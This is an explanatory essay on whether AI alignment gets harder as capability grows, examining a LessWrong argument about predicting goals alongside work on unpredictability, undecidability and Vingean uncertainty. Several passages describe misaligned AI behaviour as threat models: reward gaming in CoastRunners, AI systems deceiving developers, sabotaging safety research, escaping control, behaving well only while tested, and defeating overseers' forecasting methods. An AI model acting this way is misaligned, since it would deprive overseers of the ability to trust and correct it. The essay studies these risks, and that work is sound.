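# Does AI alignment get harder as AI systems become more capable? The argument from predicting goals

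## What does the argument claim, and in what terms?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems whose goals match what their designers intend. Many people in the field think the problem gets harder as systems become more capable, and they usually point to particular ways things could go wrong: a system that deceives its overseers, for instance, or one that gathers power because power helps with almost any goal. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, a post that appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong on 31 May 2023 under the username Max_He-Ho, offers a more general reason. It starts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Roughly, a more intelligent agent does more damage with a slightly wrong goal, so people have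 to know its goal more precisely, while the same intelligence makes the goal harder to know. (Intelligence and capability mean the same thing here: how well an agent achieves goals across many situations.)

The argument was motivated by OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's plans to rely on future AI systems for much of the safety research that still more capable systems would need. Such a plan works only if safety methods improve at least as fast as the problem grows, and Max_He-Ho complained that nobody knew either rate. The same user repeated the point in an Effective Altruism Forum comment on a proposal to align superintelligent AI in under four years. The post argues only that alignment gets harder as AI systems become more capable and gives no figure for either rate. Even if every step of the argument holds, the difficulty could rise slowly enough for safety research to keep up.

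### The vocabulary

A robot that has one parcel to deliver each morning can illustrate the terms. The robot is the *agent*, its situation at a given moment is the *state*, and the things it can do are its *actions*. It starts at a fork, where it can take the corridor or cut across the yard. After each step it receives a *reward*, a number set by a scoring rule called the *reward function*. Here the rule gives 10 for a delivery and 0 for anything else. The *return* is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less (in this example, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9). A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always take the corridor".

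The agent cannot observe the return in advance, so it has to work with an expectation. The *value function* gives, for each state, the total future reward the agent expects from there, given its policy and how the world works. To form that expectation the agent may use a *world model*, its internal means of predicting what follows from its actions. The Bellman equation ties these pieces together. For an agent that acts as well as possible it reads:

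v(s) = max over a of E[ r + γ · v(s′) ]

The value of a state s is the immediate reward r plus the value of the next state s′ discounted by the factor γ. E stands for the average over possible outcomes, and the agent takes the action a that makes this average largest.

Suppose the corridor takes two steps and always works. It is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The yard takes one step, but the gate is locked one morning in five and the robot then delivers nothing, so the yard is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore takes the corridor every day.

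Suppose the robot's world model improves. A van stands in the yard on 60 per cent of mornings, and on those mornings the gate is always open. On the other mornings it is open half the time, which gives the same overall rate of four in five. A robot that has learned this takes the yard when it sees the van (10 against 9) and the corridor when it does not (5 against 9), and its average rises from 9 to 9.6. The robot has become more capable, and its route has become harder to predict for anyone who has not noticed the van. Its value function has changed, but its reward function is the same.

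### Alignment, and two ways to miss it

An agent's *goal* is what it actually pursues after training, which may differ from the reward it was trained on. *Alignment* is a match between that goal and what the designers intend. Good behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2023) points out in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* that a chess program that loses to mediocre players need not be misaligned, since it may be trying to win and failing. He adds that a system is not aligned merely because someone has the power to force it to behave well.

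The goal can go wrong at two points. In *outer* misalignment, the reward function omits something people want. If the yard is bumpy and the designers want parcels to arrive unbroken, a robot rewarded only for delivery will carry crockery across the yard even if the ride breaks it. In a real case that Dung describes, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress towards the finish. Instead of finishing the race, the agent went round in circles, ramming another boat and a wall, and collected more points than it would have earned by racing. The game score was a *proxy objective*, an imperfect substitute for the intended goal.

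In *inner* misalignment, the reward function may be fine, but training gives the system a different goal. If every parcel in training went to a green door, a robot with the goal "reach the green door" would earn the same reward as one with the goal "reach the addressee". The two robots would behave differently only once an addressee moved to a house without a green door.

Max_He-Ho describes the inner problem a little differently, as a gap between the value function the agent has learned and the optimal one in the Bellman equation. This definition seems too broad, because the robot that knows nothing about the van has such a gap even though its goal is the one its designers chose. Dung's weak chess program is in the same position. Such gaps tend to close as an agent becomes more capable, so counting them as misalignment would weaken the argument. The argument depends on the narrower sense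 of misalignment, in which the agent has a different goal from the one its designers chose.

### The premises

Laid out in order, the argument has seven steps.

1. A more intelligent agent has a better world model, because acting well across many situations depends on foreseeing what actions lead to.
2. A better world model makes the agent's actions harder to predict, because anyone predicting them has to capture what the model captures. If the agent is sufficiently more intelligent than the observer, prediction becomes impossible.
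3. Solving alignment requires predicting either the agent's actions or its goal.
4. The goal an agent learns is always somewhat off, through outer or inner misalignment.
5. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal more effectively does more harm, judged by the intended goal.
6. So people must predict the goal of a more intelligent agent more precisely.
7. The value function depends on the world model, so it too becomes harder to predict as the model improves.

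The opening step is loose. Even if intelligent action needs a good model, it does not follow that more intelligence always brings a better one. A chess program with the rules built in, for example, has a complete model of the board from the start, and it can get stronger just by searching further ahead. Max_He-Ho concedes that reinforcement learning does not strictly require a model, and claims only a general correlation. That claim seems fair for agents working in a messy, open world.

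Max_He-Ho offers a short proof by contradiction, close to one by Yampolskiy (2019), meant to show that people cannot predict what a much more intelligent agent will do. The post then turns to predicting the agent's goals as the more realistic hope for alignment, so its argument depends mostly on the claims about goals.

The claim that alignment requires prediction depends on what counts as a solution. Max_He-Ho excludes alignment by luck, so a solution must include a well-grounded expectation that the agent's goal or behaviour matches the intended one. This expectation is a form of *assurance*, which is distinct from alignment itself, since an agent could be perfectly aligned without anyone being in a position to know it. The post's conclusion that alignment gets harder is largely about assurance.

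The premise here is that the learned goal is always somewhat off, which is stronger than the claim in the post, where Max_He-Ho says only that the goal might deviate. The argument also works with the weaker premise, provided that designers cannot rule out a deviation. The next step, from a small deviation to growing harm, relies on *overoptimisation*, in which an agent pursues a proxy past the point where the intended goal stops improving. A more capable agent is more likely to pass that point. Theorems about proxies that omit some of what people care about formally support this step.

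The wording of the last premise needs the most care, because Max_He-Ho repeatedly writes "goal/value function", as though the two were interchangeable. They differ in the robot example. The robot's value function changed when it learned about the van, so an observer who had never noticed the van would have got the value function wrong. The same observer could easily have said that the robot's goal was to make deliveries. The premise is therefore plainly right about value functions, but the example doesn't establish that it is right about goals.

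### Two strands

The premises form two separate arguments. The first concerns *required precision*, which is how close to the intended goal people must know the agent's goal to be for the risk to be acceptable. According to steps 4 to 6, required precision rises with capability. The second concerns *attainable precision*, which is how closely people can predict the goal in practice. According to the final step, which builds on the claims about world models, attainable precision falls as capability rises.

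Let T(c) be the largest tolerable error about the goal of an agent of capability c, and let E(c) be the error that people's best methods leave. Assurance is possible when E(c) is no larger than T(c). The post argues that as c grows, T shrinks and E grows. But alignment gets harder if the ratio E/T rises, so either change would be enough if the other quantity stayed constant. If methods of prediction improve faster than T shrinks, alignment gets easier, even if the post is right that T shrinks. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. Max_He-Ho acknowledges that there was no way to train an agent so that its goal would fall within a known interval, and no way to say how narrow an interval would be safe.

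The post considers three ways to predict an agent's goal. The first is to infer it from how the agent was trained, which the post argues gets harder with intelligence because the agent's value function depends on its world model. This is the only one of the three for which the post derives the growing difficulty from its own framework. The second is to read the goal off the agent's internals, as interpretability research aims to do. Max_He-Ho suspects, but does not claim to know, that this also gets harder with intelligence, on the intuition that a highly optimised system is difficult to compress into a short description. The third is to watch the agent in a secure test environment, but a clever enough agent may realise it is being tested.

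### Three senses of "harder"

"Alignment gets harder" can mean that misalignment becomes more likely, that it does more damage when it occurs, or that preventing it takes more work. These meanings are easy to confuse. Someone could hold that a map application that misreads a request and a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal present the same alignment problem, and that only the damage differs. On that view, alignment gets harder only in the sense that misalignment does more damage.

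Redwood Research studies how to keep possibly misaligned AI systems under control. Its *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* helps to distinguish the first two by describing three mechanisms. First, more capable systems are more likely to be egregiously misaligned, meaning that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them without the developers detecting it or training it out. The suspected causes are stronger reasoning that humans cannot read, more reinforcement learning on long tasks, and architectures that reason in internal numerical states instead of text. Second, companies will use more capable systems for more tasks, give them more access and check them less, because doing so is profitable. Third, more capable systems can do more harm. They can sabotage computer security or safety research more subtly while doing their assigned job, are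 more likely to escape their developers' control, and, once out, are more likely to prevail against human opposition.

Only the first of these mechanisms makes misalignment more likely. The other two increase the damage it would do. The growth in use doesn't depend on the agent's goal, because a company could also increase the potential damage by giving a mediocre system control of something important. A company can therefore limit some of the growing damage by restricting access, even if no one gets better at predicting goals.

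Likelihood and damage need not rise at the same time either. Redwood Research expects egregious misalignment to become plausible (more than 5 per cent likely) well before the overall risk, without focused countermeasures, reaches the equivalent of a 3 per cent chance of AI takeover. It expects this less strongly for systems that still reason in readable text. The article also gives one person's rough estimates of how unmitigated risk grows, which are very uncertain and not based on measurement. For AI systems that triple the pace of AI research and development, the risk is about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of takeover. This rises to about 5 per cent at ten times the pace, and to 25 per cent for systems just able to automate the research fully. If these estimates are even roughly right, risk rises sharply within a fairly narrow range of capability.

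Redwood's breakdown covers little about how much work prevention takes, since its estimates assume that nobody makes a special effort. In the post, by contrast, the strand on attainable precision is about work, and the strand on required precision is about damage, because the same small error does more damage in a more capable agent. Neither strand shows that a given error in the goal becomes more common. The chance of misalignment rises only if every agent whose goal falls outside the tolerable margin counts as misaligned, and then it rises simply because the margin has narrowed. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, which places alignment scenarios on a scale of difficulty, also emphasizes work, since verifying that a system is aligned becomes harder towards the upper end of its scale.

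### Dung's version

Dung reaches the same conclusion as the post, but with a different argument, in the academic journal *Synthese*. He begins with two existing systems, the CoastRunners agent and ChatGPT as of January 2023, and asks what their failures have in common. He concludes that misalignment is hard to predict, hard to remedy and sometimes hard to detect. He also concludes that it occurs under different training methods, makes systems less useful, and is to some degree the default result of machine learning. He then asks how each feature would change in a system that matches or exceeds humans in most important domains.

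He argues that alignment gets harder in all three senses. Misalignment becomes more likely because a more capable agent is better at finding cases where the reward differs from what its designers intended. It does more damage because a powerful system with the wrong goal might permanently disempower humanity. It also takes more work to prevent, because people struggle to judge whether a system that is better than they are at science is producing knowledge or plausible nonsense, and a system that understood its own situation might behave well only until it no longer had to. Developers have so far fixed misalignment largely by trial and error, which will no longer be an option once a single error could be irreversible.

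Two examples are a thin base for claims about systems nobody had built, and Dung presents the result as a reason for concern, not a proof. But his case makes no use of the premise that better world models make goals harder to predict, so it would survive if that premise failed. It is less clear that the two texts count as independent voices. Dung submitted his paper nine days before the post appeared, and Max_He-Ho's profile lists, beside the post, a later paper by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), *Misalignment or misuse?*

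They also differ over what a goal is. Max_He-Ho means something represented inside the agent, and warns against definitions on which a goal is just a generalisation about behaviour. Dung's definition is much closer to those, since it says a system has a goal when attributing the goal to it helps people to predict, understand or control what it does. On this definition, a goal that no observer could ever use or grasp is hardly a goal at all. The claim that goals become impossible to predict is then difficult even to state, so the post's argument depends on goals being represented inside the agent.

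Dung also lists considerations on the other side. Misaligned systems are less useful, which gives companies some reason not to deploy them, though he thinks the commercial and military incentives to deploy very capable systems would be strong. He also observes that human raters would have marked down many of ChatGPT's false or offensive answers had they come up in training; the model had failed to generalise from the feedback it received. A more capable model might generalise better and so end up closer to what its designers wanted. If so, capability can itself reduce the error in the learned goal, whereas the post's strand on required precision tends to assume that the error stays fixed and becomes more dangerous as capability grows.

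## Is a more intelligent agent's behaviour impossible to predict?

Max_He-Ho argues that an agent's actions get harder to predict as it improves and eventually become impossible to predict, but offers a proof only of the second claim. Other authors have tried to reach similar conclusions from the mathematics of computation.

### The proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy (2019) gave the original proof in *Unpredictability of AI*. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so no person can predict its decisions.

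The version in *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* compares world models instead of decisions. Line by line, it runs:

1. Agent B is less intelligent than agent A.
2. Lower intelligence means a worse world model, so B's model is less accurate than A's.
3. Suppose that B can nevertheless predict what A will do.
4. A's behaviour depends on A's model, so B's less accurate model would have to predict A's more accurate one.
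5. That is a contradiction, so B cannot predict A.

However, "less accurate" compares the two models as wholes. B can know less about the world than A does and still know enough about A to predict what it will do in a particular situation. The parcel robot, for example, has learned that the gate is always open when a van stands in the yard. A neighbour who watches for a few weeks notices that the robot crosses the yard on mornings with a van and takes the corridor on other mornings. She knows nothing about the gate, yet she predicts the route every day because she has learned the robot's policy without learning the world model behind it.

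Some situations leave a capable agent no choice. If a chess player in check has only one legal move, a beginner who knows the rules can predict it, even if the player is the strongest program in the world. Competence also makes an agent easier to predict when one action is clearly best and the observer can work out which, because a weaker agent might make any of several mistakes instead.

Yampolskiy's version does not mention models, so the neighbour is not a direct counterexample to it. But his argument proves less than it may seem to. A system can be smarter than any person without deciding differently from people on every occasion, so the contradiction arises only if someone could predict all of its decisions. Yampolskiy in fact claims only that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict specific actions, and he adds that better-than-random statistical analysis remains possible.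 He also cites work on physical processes whose large-scale behaviour is predictable even though nobody can predict their details without running them step by step.

Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. He does not derive this rule, and it fits poorly with a remark he quotes from the wiki Arbital. The remark is that a system less competent than people overall might still surprise them if it searches among options that people handle badly. On that view, an agent may be hard to predict because it thinks differently, even if it is no more intelligent than the predictor.

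### Can the observer make up the difference?

B might have an advantage other than accuracy, since its model could be simpler or faster than A's and so let B simulate A efficiently. Max_He-Ho anticipates this and replies that most environments reward speed and economy as well as accuracy. Other things being equal, a more intelligent agent has had more exposure to these pressures, so it should have less inefficiency for B to exploit. Artificial neural networks are also already much faster than people.

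This is a reasonable guess about an unaided person competing with a machine. But the conclusion was supposed to follow by definition, and it now rests on an expectation about how agents develop. Max_He-Ho accordingly calls B's success "implausible in practice" instead of contradictory. The reply also covers only a B that has the better algorithm. Developers can instead use more computation, for example by running a computer for a day to predict a decision that the agent will make in a second.

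Developers usually have the agent's code as well, so they can run a copy in a sealed-off environment, give it the situation they are interested in and see what it does. A defender of the proof could object that a predictor using the copy is no longer less intelligent than A, because the copy is as intelligent as A. This objection saves the proof, but B then no longer represents people with computers, whose ability to predict is what matters for safety.

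A copy of an agent reproduces the original's choice only if it receives the same inputs and random numbers, so using one to predict an agent in the open world requires forecasting the world too. Running the copy in advance for every decision would also take a lot of compute. The post's argument is therefore stronger against continuous, exact prediction of a working agent than against prediction in general, and the post allows that good approximations of an agent's value function may be possible.

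### The halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue from a theorem about computers rather than from a comparison of intellects. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem, so no such test can exist.

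Suppose such a test existed, and could always report correctly whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I, isolated from the outside world, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops on I, because only then does it reach the harmful step. Applying the test to the new program would therefore show whether T stops on I. Since T and I could be any program and input, the test would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

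Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the point. No procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. They conclude that no algorithm can contain every such machine by blocking it exactly when it would do harm.

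This argument hardly depends on intelligence. The harmful program in the proof has two instructions and need not be intelligent, and an ordinary laptop is also a universal machine, apart from its limited memory. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that prediction gets harder as AI systems become more capable.

Jaime Sevilla and John Burden replied a few weeks later in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They accept that no test works for every program, but point out that engineers want to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved that much larger pieces of software, including an operating system, do what their specifications require. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement,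 but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are much more pessimistic about prediction, make the same point about calculators, which manufacturers build reliably even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They note that formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets a specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains, but they think a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. Sevilla and Burden answer that a very capable AI does not need to run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their system is not universal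 in the relevant way. They point out that large language models can already simulate any Turing machine.

That ability matters less than they suggest. A web browser runs whatever programs websites send it, and nobody can predict in general what those programs will compute. Engineers can still try to prove that none of them can read the files on the user's disk. Such a proof requires a barrier that holds whatever the program does. Sevilla and Burden concede that a complex system may have consequences that nobody foresees in practice, and regard this as a serious source of risk.

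Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions the result even for arbitrary machines. He develops a separate formalism for traits such as being contained or moral, and finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether having such a trait is decidable. On his account, a test for an arbitrary machine is not necessarily logically impossible.

### Finite machines and machines that rewrite themselves

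Unlike Turing's idealised computers, real computers have finite memory, so predicting their behaviour is possible in principle. A machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, and someone could in theory check them all. In practice this is infeasible, because even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

It may be better to design a system so that it needs no exhaustive check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But they argue that developers can assemble provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned, if the system always stops after finitely many steps. This approach makes the large assumption that someone has written down what counts as aligned.

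In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that a guarantee for one finite system is not enough if the system can rewrite itself. He grants that one fixed finite system can be checked, though perhaps not in any feasible time. But no algorithm can determine, for arbitrary systems, whether one that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. He proves this by applying Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of staying safe under modification. He argues that handing the check to a second AI does not help, because any supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and need its own supervisor.

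As before, the theorem covers arbitrary cases, so developers could still check each new version before they run it, or accept only modifications that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices because they limit how freely the system can change, slow it down or weaken the guarantee. He calls a system "general" only if it keeps modifying itself without limit, so a fixed model would count as narrow however capable it was. The preprint gives a good reason to be wary of unrestricted self-modification, but much less reason to think that capability alone makes a system unpredictable.

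### How complex must a predictor be?

An older theorem comes closer to the intuition behind the post, that a simple mind cannot foresee what a complex one will do. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that guess the next symbol in an endless sequence of zeros and ones. He measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A predictor succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes, and it may use unlimited data, memory and time. Legg proved that any predictor p that succeeds on every sequence of complexity up to n satisfies

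K(p) ≥ n − c

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for p, and c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. A predictor that can handle everything up to a high level of complexity must itself be complex.

The proof constructs a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of p's prediction, so p is wrong every time. The program that generates this sequence is just p with an added instruction to flip its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as complex as itself, and a predictor that succeeds on every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least roughly n. If p gives probabilities instead, the sequence can always take the symbol to which p assigns the lower probability, and p then does no better than a coin toss.

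This is a worst-case result about whole classes of sequences, because each predictor fails on a sequence made specially for it. A forecaster who cares about only one sequence is in a better position, since the program that generates a computable sequence also predicts it and is hardly more complex than the sequence itself. Using that program to predict is the mathematical counterpart of running a copy of an agent. Simple predictors can also succeed on very complex sequences. A sequence of ten thousand random digits followed by endless zeros takes a long program to generate, but a predictor that always guesses zero makes no mistakes after the ten-thousandth digit.

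Legg also found that the sequences that demand complex predictors are practically impossible to compute. One short program can learn to predict every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. That limit exceeds 10³⁰ steps by the hundredth symbol, so any real machine would stay within it. For real machines, the obstacle is the amount of computation that prediction takes. The short program works by running every program up to a given length, which is infeasible, and a version of the theorem holds again once computing time counts towards complexity.

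Something close to the worst case could realistically occur if an agent could simulate its overseers' forecasting method and wanted to defeat it. The agent could then do whatever the overseers thought least likely. Keeping the method secret from the agent would give the overseers some protection.

Legg extends his theorem to reinforcement learning, where an agent has to predict rewards, and concludes that very powerful agents are necessarily complex. But this result is about what an agent needs to predict many different environments. People may need far less to predict that one agent.

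### The self-prediction argument

Since the halting problem leaves room for checks on particular systems, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum looked for an argument that would rule out such checks for any highly intelligent system. They presented it in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. A *safety-prediction algorithm*, in their terms, predicts whether a system's behaviour will lead to outcomes in some target set, such as the outcomes in which humanity survives. *Deliberation* is the weighing of reasons to decide what to do or believe. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

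1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm exists for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent can use it to predict with certainty the results of those deliberations that make outcomes outside the target set more or less likely.
3. So there can be no such algorithm.

The opening premise rests on the intuition that one has to work through the reasons for a decision to know what they favour. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that they cannot derive it from first principles. They do not deny that an outsider who knew enough about someone's brain could predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille. But the calculation would take far more work than making the choice, so the person could not use it to shorten the deliberation.

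They support the other premise with three claims. The first is that a safety-prediction algorithm would cover the agent's deliberations about potentially harmful actions. The second is that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any procedure sufficiently simpler than itself. The third is that the algorithm must be simpler than the agent, because a more complex one might also be intelligent and would then need its own safety check.

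The argument seems to rest on a confusion between knowing that a choice will be safe and knowing what the choice will be. Suppose the parcel robot can reach only the corridor and the yard, and both are harmless. Given a proof of this, the robot knows that its decision will be safe, but it still has to work out which route is faster. A safety-prediction algorithm therefore exists, and the intuition about deliberation still holds. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a highly intelligent agent will usually have harmful options as well, so its safety depends on how it weighs its reasons. The argument is stronger for such agents, but it no longer covers every intelligent system.

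The paper discusses three ways around its argument. Developers might build an AI that cannot run its own safety algorithm, or one that cannot read its own code, but the paper finds no practical way to do either. There might also be a predictor that is more complex than the AI without being intelligent. The paper dismisses this as hypothetical, but checking every state a program can reach is an example, although it would take too much computation for large systems.

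The remaining way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to settle for probabilistic predictions. The paper concedes that ruling these out would require the premise that no intelligent system can predict its own decisions with high probability, yet people do this all the time. In one of the paper's examples, a person is fairly confident, without much reflection, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The paper concludes that the argument counts against provably safe AI but doesn't apply to safety forecasts that give probabilities.

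In a shorter follow-up on LessWrong, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn called the argument inessential to the essay's main point and relied on the halting problem instead. One commenter replied that if the point was that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI, it was already well known.

### The good regulator theorem

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum drew another objection to probabilistic prediction from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator keeps a system within desired limits, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. If controlling an AI requires a structural copy of it, they argued, the controller would be at least as complex as the AI and possibly as dangerous.

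The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby's abstract limits it to a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple". In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that the proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. They add that artificial life researchers, who build simple lifelike systems, have produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

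Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. An observer first chooses a set of acceptable states, for example those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. An agent counts as a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, the agent and its environment stay within that set forever. The theorem states that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer describes the agent. So the theorem does not require the agent to contain a structural copy of its environment. A thermostat can keep a room warm without a model of the people who open the windows, and by the same reasoning a device that cuts an AI's power need not reproduce the AI's thinking. The good regulator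 theorem cannot show whether such a device would work against a very capable AI.

### What prediction remains possible

People probably cannot foresee every action of an agent much more capable than they are. If they could do so easily, they would have little need for the agent. But none of the proofs rules out forecasts for a particular system that are coarse, allow for error or hold only within set limits. Yampolskiy concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible but that safer AI is still worth pursuing, because people can make some predictions about the systems they design. Alfonseca and colleagues also allow that, in the best case, a test for harm could have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

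A small error rate may still be too large. Suppose a forecast that an agent's next action will be harmless is wrong once in a million times, and the errors are independent. Over a million actions, the chance of at least one unforeseen harmful action is about 63 per cent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore ask for error margins that provably hold, but they know of no reliable way to obtain them for systems likely to be generally intelligent. Margins estimated from past behaviour are reliable only to the extent that new situations resemble past ones, and Yampolskiy expects prediction to be most limited in unfamiliar domains. A physical limit, such as a locked gate the robot cannot open, depends much less on that resemblance, but it also prevents the robot from making deliveries on the other side.

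## Does safety require predicting an agent's actions or goals?

People may not need to predict a capable agent's actions if they know what it is trying to achieve. For example, they can predict that a champion chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict its next move. This is the usual objection to worries about unpredictable AI. Max_He-Ho partly accepts it, since the post gives up on predicting actions and turns to goals. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject it because they think people can't work out an agent's goal unless they can already predict what it will do.

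### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, set out the idea behind the objection in two posts from October 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. In the second he asks what he expects to see if Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is better than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. He would guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only how he expects the game to end, because he gives more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

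His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. To be confident, he must believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get there. He does not need to know the city himself, or even where the journey starts.

When an agent's goal is known, greater capability makes the outcome easier to predict, because the agent is more likely to succeed. It does not reduce uncertainty about what the goal is. Suppose a driver will reach the airport only if that is where they mean to go, and the passenger is 99 per cent sure that it is. If the driver finds the way 60 per cent of the time, the chance of arriving is 0.99 × 0.60, or about 59 per cent. If the driver finds it 99 per cent of the time, the chance is about 98 per cent. But if the passenger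 is only 50 per cent sure of the destination, the chance of arriving is at most 50 per cent, even with a perfect driver.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind, in which observers become less sure of an agent's exact actions and more sure of their final result as the agent gets smarter. The term refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor turned down a story about a superhuman mind, saying that nobody could write it.

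Uncertainty about a skilled agent's actions is different from uncertainty about something random. In Arbital's example, an observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might make in a given position. A second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The observer makes the same predictions for both players in any one position, but expects Deep Blue to do far better over a whole game. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests a strong idea that the observer missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

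Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that intelligence had much to do with being able to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. One pointed out that a pinball's path is hard to calculate, yet the ball always ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another answered that the chances of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish, but the chances of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to show that he will win, because one also has to know that he is trying to. A third compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20 °C, which keeps a room at that temperature even though nobody can say when the heating will come on. If that comparison holds, the effect is not mysterious and does not require much intelligence.

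The forecast can still fail. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, drew lessons from the first wins by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, against a top professional. He later added a note that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game, which it was presumably also trying to win, had at least partly invalidated the piece.

A further limit, which matters more for safety, is that knowing an agent's goal lets us predict only the features of the outcome that the goal specifies. Kasparov's opponent can be nearly certain of losing without knowing how many pawns will be left on the board. This uncertainty is harmless in chess, but it would matter a great deal if the pawns stood for things people wanted to keep.

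### Three views of a utility function

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the chess objection "intriguing but fallacious". They agree that safety does not require a forecast of every output, which would defeat the purpose of having the system. But they ask how anyone comes to know the system's goal. They describe the goal as a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it, and distinguish three views of what a utility function is.

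On the first view, a goal is a summary of behaviour. Rabbits like carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. Decision theorists who define preferences by the bets someone would accept hold a view of this kind, as do supporters of active inference, a theory of the mind in which a system's goals are the states it tends to occupy. Whether an AI system wants to hurt people then depends on whether it tends to hurt people, so it is circular to use what it wants as evidence of what it tends to do.

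The circularity is weaker than they suggest. People can observe a tendency in past cases and expect it in new ones, which is how most spectators know that Kasparov plays to win. This ordinary induction works as long as the new cases resemble the old. But it is still a way of predicting behaviour, so on this view knowing the goal is not an alternative to prediction.

The second view is that the agent acquires its utility function in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Once released into the world with access to red paint, it starts painting the ground red, because it had learned to prefer red floors. Before its release, nobody could have told whether it had that goal or the goal of finding the red square. In *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn adds that developers can find out what a chess program has learned by running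 it, but this is not feasible with a general system that might be dangerous. They would need a way to predict what the system has learned without running it.

This isn't circular, however, because if the goal is a fact about the inside of the agent, people could in principle read it there without first forecasting behaviour. A commenter defending the essay under Kuhn's post concedes this, saying that people must predict either the utility function or the behaviour, and that interpretability is nowhere near able to do the former. That is a claim about the current state of research, which can change. It also describes the inner alignment problem, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. Since the second view fits present AI systems best, what they call the prediction problem seems to be largely the familiar problem of inner alignment.

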